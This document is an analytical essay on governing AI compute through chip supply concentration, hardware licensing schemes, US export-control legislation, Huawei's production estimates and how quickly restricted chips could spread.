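Fabrication is even more concentrated. TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins processors, including NVIDIA's, to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's 2026 supply of this memory at 73 times what Chinese factories can make for Huawei.

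Large cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

Chip-level rules are possible because a government would need to persuade or compel only a few companies. If NVIDIA added a licence check to its next design, most new computing power would soon include it, and buyers could not easily choose a chip without it. But misuse would be serious, because a hospital, university or whole country that lost its licence would have no alternative supplier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites warnings that oppressive officials could abuse tools such as chip registries. Established AI companies might also use control over computing to hold back academic and open-source research.

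### Who could hold the keys

NVIDIA already signs its chips' firmware, so it could issue licences without a new institution, and it knows the hardware well enough to fix a flaw quickly. The main risk is a conflict of interest, because NVIDIA would lose sales if it cut off a large customer.

A government can also influence a chip maker. NVIDIA's chairman, Harvey Jones, said on 17 November 2026 that the board did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back as chief executive, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The Korea Times reports that Huang returned within days at President Trump's behest. A president with such influence over NVIDIA might also affect whom it licenses.

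The exporting state could hold the keys instead. The US government can bind every American chip maker at once, and it has courts and intelligence agencies to investigate smuggling. The main risk is that officials would use the keys as leverage in unrelated disputes. Buyers have reason to worry, because the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again within months, and later approved the H200 with a 25 percent tariff. If chips needed monthly American licences, buyers would face such reversals even after paying for the chips.

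If the importing state held the keys, a foreign government could not shut down that state's hospitals or companies. Local inspectors could enter data centres, and operators could challenge a refusal in their own courts. But the importing government could also license smuggled chips or its own secret project, which would defeat the exporter's purpose. An authoritarian government could deny computing power to its critics.

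Petrie and colleagues propose sharing authority among several governments, so that all or a majority of them must approve. The best case for this is that no country can license a secret project alone. The risk depends on how many signatures each offline licence requires. If it needs k signatures from a group of n governments, the number that can stop a chip by refusing to sign is

n − k + 1.

The table applies this to five governments. The last column assumes that each one signs 90 percent of the time, independently of the others.

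| Signatures needed | Governments that can stop the chip by refusing | Chance that a renewal succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 99.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 59% |

If a chip needs signatures from all five governments to run, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips. If one signature is enough, all five must agree to stop a chip, so any government can keep its own secret project running over the others' objections. Requiring a majority is a compromise between these risks, but three allies could still act together against the other two.

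Ansari rates joint approval of training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear who would choose the signers or what should happen when one doesn't respond. Ansari also mentions proposals to require several countries' consent before anyone disables a chip remotely, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

### The contest in Washington

In the United States, Congress and the president disagree about who should control exports of advanced chips. US law lets the Commerce Department allow or block these exports without consulting Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would require licences for certain chips going to countries such as China and Russia, and the government would have to notify Congress before approving a licence. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that the bill copies the review process for major arms sales.

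Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the bill. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsor it in the Senate. Mast opposes selling H200s to China. Banks and Warren want to close the routes by which China gets advanced chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

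David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, endorsed a post accusing the bill of trying to limit Trump's authority. The conservative activist Laura Loomer warned in January that if the Democrats won the House, their leader Hakeem Jeffries could approve chip sales to China. The Democrats won, and in November Jeffries said he strongly supported the restrictions. Loomer's prediction looks wrong so far, but she had a fair point, since a power given to Congress passes to whichever party wins the next election.

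The bill might also give Congress less control than its supporters hope. A president can veto a resolution blocking an arms sale, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override. If chip exports followed the same process, a president could usually still approve them over Congress's objection, but Congress would learn of each planned sale beforehand.

The MATCH Act targets chip factories rather than finished chips. According to The Standard, it would press allies to stop selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China and servicing it there. This would mainly affect ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The bill's sponsor, Republican senator Pete Ricketts, cites national security concerns about NVIDIA's relationship with Megaspeed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on such equipment were crucial to keeping America's technological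 lead. The bill would help keep the chip supply concentrated, which makes chip rules workable, but it would also give the United States more control over what foreign companies may sell.

The November 2026 rule restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies, but its legal basis is disputed. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority to regulate these rentals. At the December hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, called remote access by Chinese developers unacceptable and asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology without permanent oversight (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

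The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The bill may also restrict remote access, because the White House has added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres. Administration officials have also given technical comments on the MATCH Act. In November The Korea Times described these comments as engagement but not an endorsement.

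A measure in the Senate's version of the defence bill may still not become law. In October 2025 the Senate passed another chip bill by Banks and Warren, the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators later removed it from the defence bill because the White House opposed it. Some commentators want the new measure removed too. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues for a defence bill that does not harm the AI chip industry.

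NVIDIA has been one of the strongest lobbyists against limits on renting, according to The Information, cited by The Korea Times. But on 30 November it signalled it was open to supporting government limits on exports to US adversaries.

### Fears of hidden access

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chips. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoors.

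The dispute began weeks after the United States allowed H20 sales to resume, and about two months after lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act. Public debate about adding such features had made it easier to suspect that chips already had them. Because NVIDIA publishes little about its security circuits, foreign buyers have to take much of its denial on trust.

NVIDIA's tracking software began as an option for customers, but the company later made it compulsory for some overseas cloud companies. This doesn't show that the H20 had a hidden function, since NVIDIA openly declares the software.

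Other importing countries may react less dramatically. CSIS compares restricted chips with the American F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the jet, partly because they worried that the US could control it through its software and partly because of its cost. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if buyers begin to see American chips as tools of US policy.

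The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country that rejects the F-35 can buy a capable European fighter, but switching to a European or Israeli designer of AI chips wouldn't remove American control. The designer would probably still need TSMC to make the chips, and under the November rule TSMC may need an American licence to ship them.

Buyers also have little bargaining power while demand exceeds supply. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cut NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said it would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. In the longer term, NVIDIA could lose customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*.

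Countries with few AI chips have even less influence. Ansari cites research that divides poorer countries into a "Compute South", which is badly placed to shape how AI develops, and a "Compute Desert", which has hardly any computing to govern. Choosing which governments hold the keys based on their role in making or owning chips would leave out both groups.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

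In written remarks to Congress in December 2026, Huang argued that banning all chip sales to China would push it to build up its own industry. He accepts some limits for national security, but thinks America is stronger when its companies compete within them. On this view, if Chinese companies keep using American chips, they will keep depending on American technology, and Huawei will have less chance to catch up. NVIDIA would profit from such sales, and Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion.

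Louis-Vincent Gave, head of the financial firm Gavekal, compares the strategy to a drug dealer hooking a customer to gain power over him. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disputed the dependence argument in January. He wrote that China is determined to develop its own chips whatever America does, so selling it chips only gives it "a big boost" in the meantime. Anthropic has an interest here too, because it competes with Chinese developers who would use the chips.

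China's treatment of the H200 supports Amodei's view of what the Chinese government wants. In December 2025, Chinese officials considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. NVIDIA told American regulators in August 2026 that China had restricted the sale of some H200 products.

These limits have reportedly left 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100, so those chips would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026. A government willing to leave that much computing power in warehouses is unlikely to let its companies become dependent on American chips.

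Chinese companies still want Western chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on renting "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Chinese chips also have unstable and poorly documented software, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Huang is therefore right that Chinese companies depend on these chips to some extent, but this gives the United States little lasting leverage if the Chinese government can limit imports whenever it chooses.

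Huang's other claim, that a ban strengthens Chinese chip makers, is more plausible over the long run. A ban gives Huawei guaranteed customers and revenue to spend on research. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while buyers get around loose ones. In the next few years, though, Huawei's problem is making enough chips, which more customers cannot solve.

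### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It made the estimate by adding up how many chips each of Huawei's sources of memory can support.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper, slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
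| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out this year. A 950DT has roughly half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so the 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory equal about 120,000 H100s, or 0.5 percent of NVIDIA's output. The exact mix is uncertain, but even the top of Epoch AI's range puts Huawei's whole output at 6 percent of NVIDIA's.

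Chinese factories will make much more memory by 2028, when Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's supply to be 11 times what Huawei gets from them. But NVIDIA will also get about nine times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte, so Huawei's output relative to NVIDIA's would be

1 ÷ (11 × 9) ≈ 1 percent.

If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its Chinese supply of memory, it would have 11 times as much in total and could reach about 11 percent. Huawei's factories also lag in fabrication. Export controls keep China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area through 2030.

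Comparing chips by arithmetic speed alone understates Huawei's ability to run models, which also depends on how fast chips read memory. Huawei's 950DT reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, faster than NVIDIA's H100 and half as fast as its B300. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 costs $40,000, the two provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's 2026 chips have a combined bandwidth of about 3.9 million terabytes a second. If every NVIDIA chip sold this year were a B300, NVIDIA's total would be about 47 million. Huawei's total would then be about 8 percent of NVIDIA's, twice the percentage for arithmetic speed, although NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips would lower that figure.

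Huawei also partly makes up for its weaker chips by joining more of them into one machine. Its CloudMatrix system has 384 chips, compared with 72 in NVIDIA's rack.

American sales could easily exceed Huawei's production. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concludes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million H200s in a single year would give China more AI computing power than it could produce by itself until at least 2028 or 2029. By rated speed, those chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. Huang's policy could therefore delay Chinese independence only by first making Chinese AI developers considerably stronger.

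### DeepSeek on Huawei chips

A country can run capable models without matching NVIDIA's output. A reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk commented that DeepSeek's V4 model supported Huawei's Ascend chips from the day of its release, and that these chips were the main way to run it. The reader added that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered large numbers of them within weeks. This is weak evidence by itself, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models.

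The evidence on training is more mixed. Hugging Face says that developers are starting to train models on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. But the Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest developers trained them on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. American officials have said the same about DeepSeek.

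DeepSeek's support for Ascend shows that China could keep its models running if it lost access to American chips, but not that DeepSeek could have made V4 without those chips.

Huawei's own data centre in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of what Chinese hardware could do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its Ascend chips equal 81,000 H100s. DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same rated arithmetic speed as H100s. If the site worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's cluster did, it could repeat that training run in

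2,800,000 ÷ 81,000 ≈ 35 hours.

Weaker software would slow it down, but even at a quarter of that efficiency it would need less than a week. The site still has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*. American control over chips can therefore limit how many large models China trains and how widely it runs them, but it probably can't keep China from training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size.

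### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 study sorts 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to being used. The table lists the main examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
| Near term | Location checks in software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
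| Needs research and development | Operation counters on the chip, guarantee processors, off-switches, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Joint approval of training runs, limits built into chips on how many can work together |

A mechanism rated "near term" needs engineering but no basic research. One rated as still needing research and development is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari took the ratings from published studies and chose the more cautious rating where those studies disagreed. The ratings are a reasonable guide to what exists, though nobody tested the mechanisms for Ansari's study.

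The verification mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least ready. A government can already inspect a data centre on its own territory, but a rival government that wants continuous proof of how much computing a training run used would need the chips to count their operations in a way their owner can't falsify.

Ansari argues that such hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and leave evidence when a government tampers with its own chips. It needn't withstand every attack. A government laboratory can probably break into a single chip, but breaking into thousands would be impractical. A more serious danger is that a government secretly alters the design or the factory, because one change could affect every chip.

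Ansari estimates from earlier work that on-chip counters would need 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years to become widespread enough. If work began in December 2026, the first chips would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and they would become widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Ansari warns that by then chip production may be too dispersed for a small group of companies to put the mechanism into nearly every new chip. Epoch AI's forecasts show Huawei far behind through 2030, which suggests there is time to develop the mechanism. The forecasts give much less information about the years when the new chips would be spreading. Huawei plans to begin stacking its processor circuits vertically in 2030, and China may have its own advanced lithography machines some time after that.

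### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Four years seems slow for an industry that grows this fast. Suppose the world's installed computing power grows g-fold each year and nobody retires any chips. A stock of 1 becomes gⁿ after n years. The old chips still contribute 1, so their share is 1/gⁿ and the share of new chips is

1 − g⁻ⁿ.

Computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the past year, according to a November 2026 figure from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025. The table includes two slower rates because this growth may not last.

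| Yearly growth, g | New share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 2.6 | 62% | 85% | 98% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 99% |

At the current rate, new chips would make up 90 percent of all computing power after two years and five months. This estimate doesn't count the retirement of old chips, which would raise the share slightly. Epoch AI also leaves retirements out of its sales data, and thinks they have little effect because recent chips make up so much of the total.

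Ansari's figure of four years therefore seems cautious if every new chip has the mechanism from the start. But NVIDIA might add it to one generation while still selling the previous one, and other designers might follow later or never. If only 80 percent of new computing power came from chips with the mechanism, those chips would provide 78 percent of all computing power after four years and never more than 80 percent.

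Delays in developing restricted chips matter more than the speed of their roll-out. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, finishing the design in four years instead of 18 months would leave about 11 times as much unrestricted computing power in the world when the first restricted chip went on sale.

Chips without the mechanism could still be a lot of hardware, even as a small share of the total. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the installed stock exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, more than 7,000 times the computing power DeepSeek used to train V3. If all later chips had the mechanism, the chips installed by then would make up only about 2 percent of the total after four years at the current growth rate. They would be too few to compete with the largest AI companies, but enough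 to train and run many models that are dangerous by today's standards. Anyone trying to avoid a licence would want to buy them.
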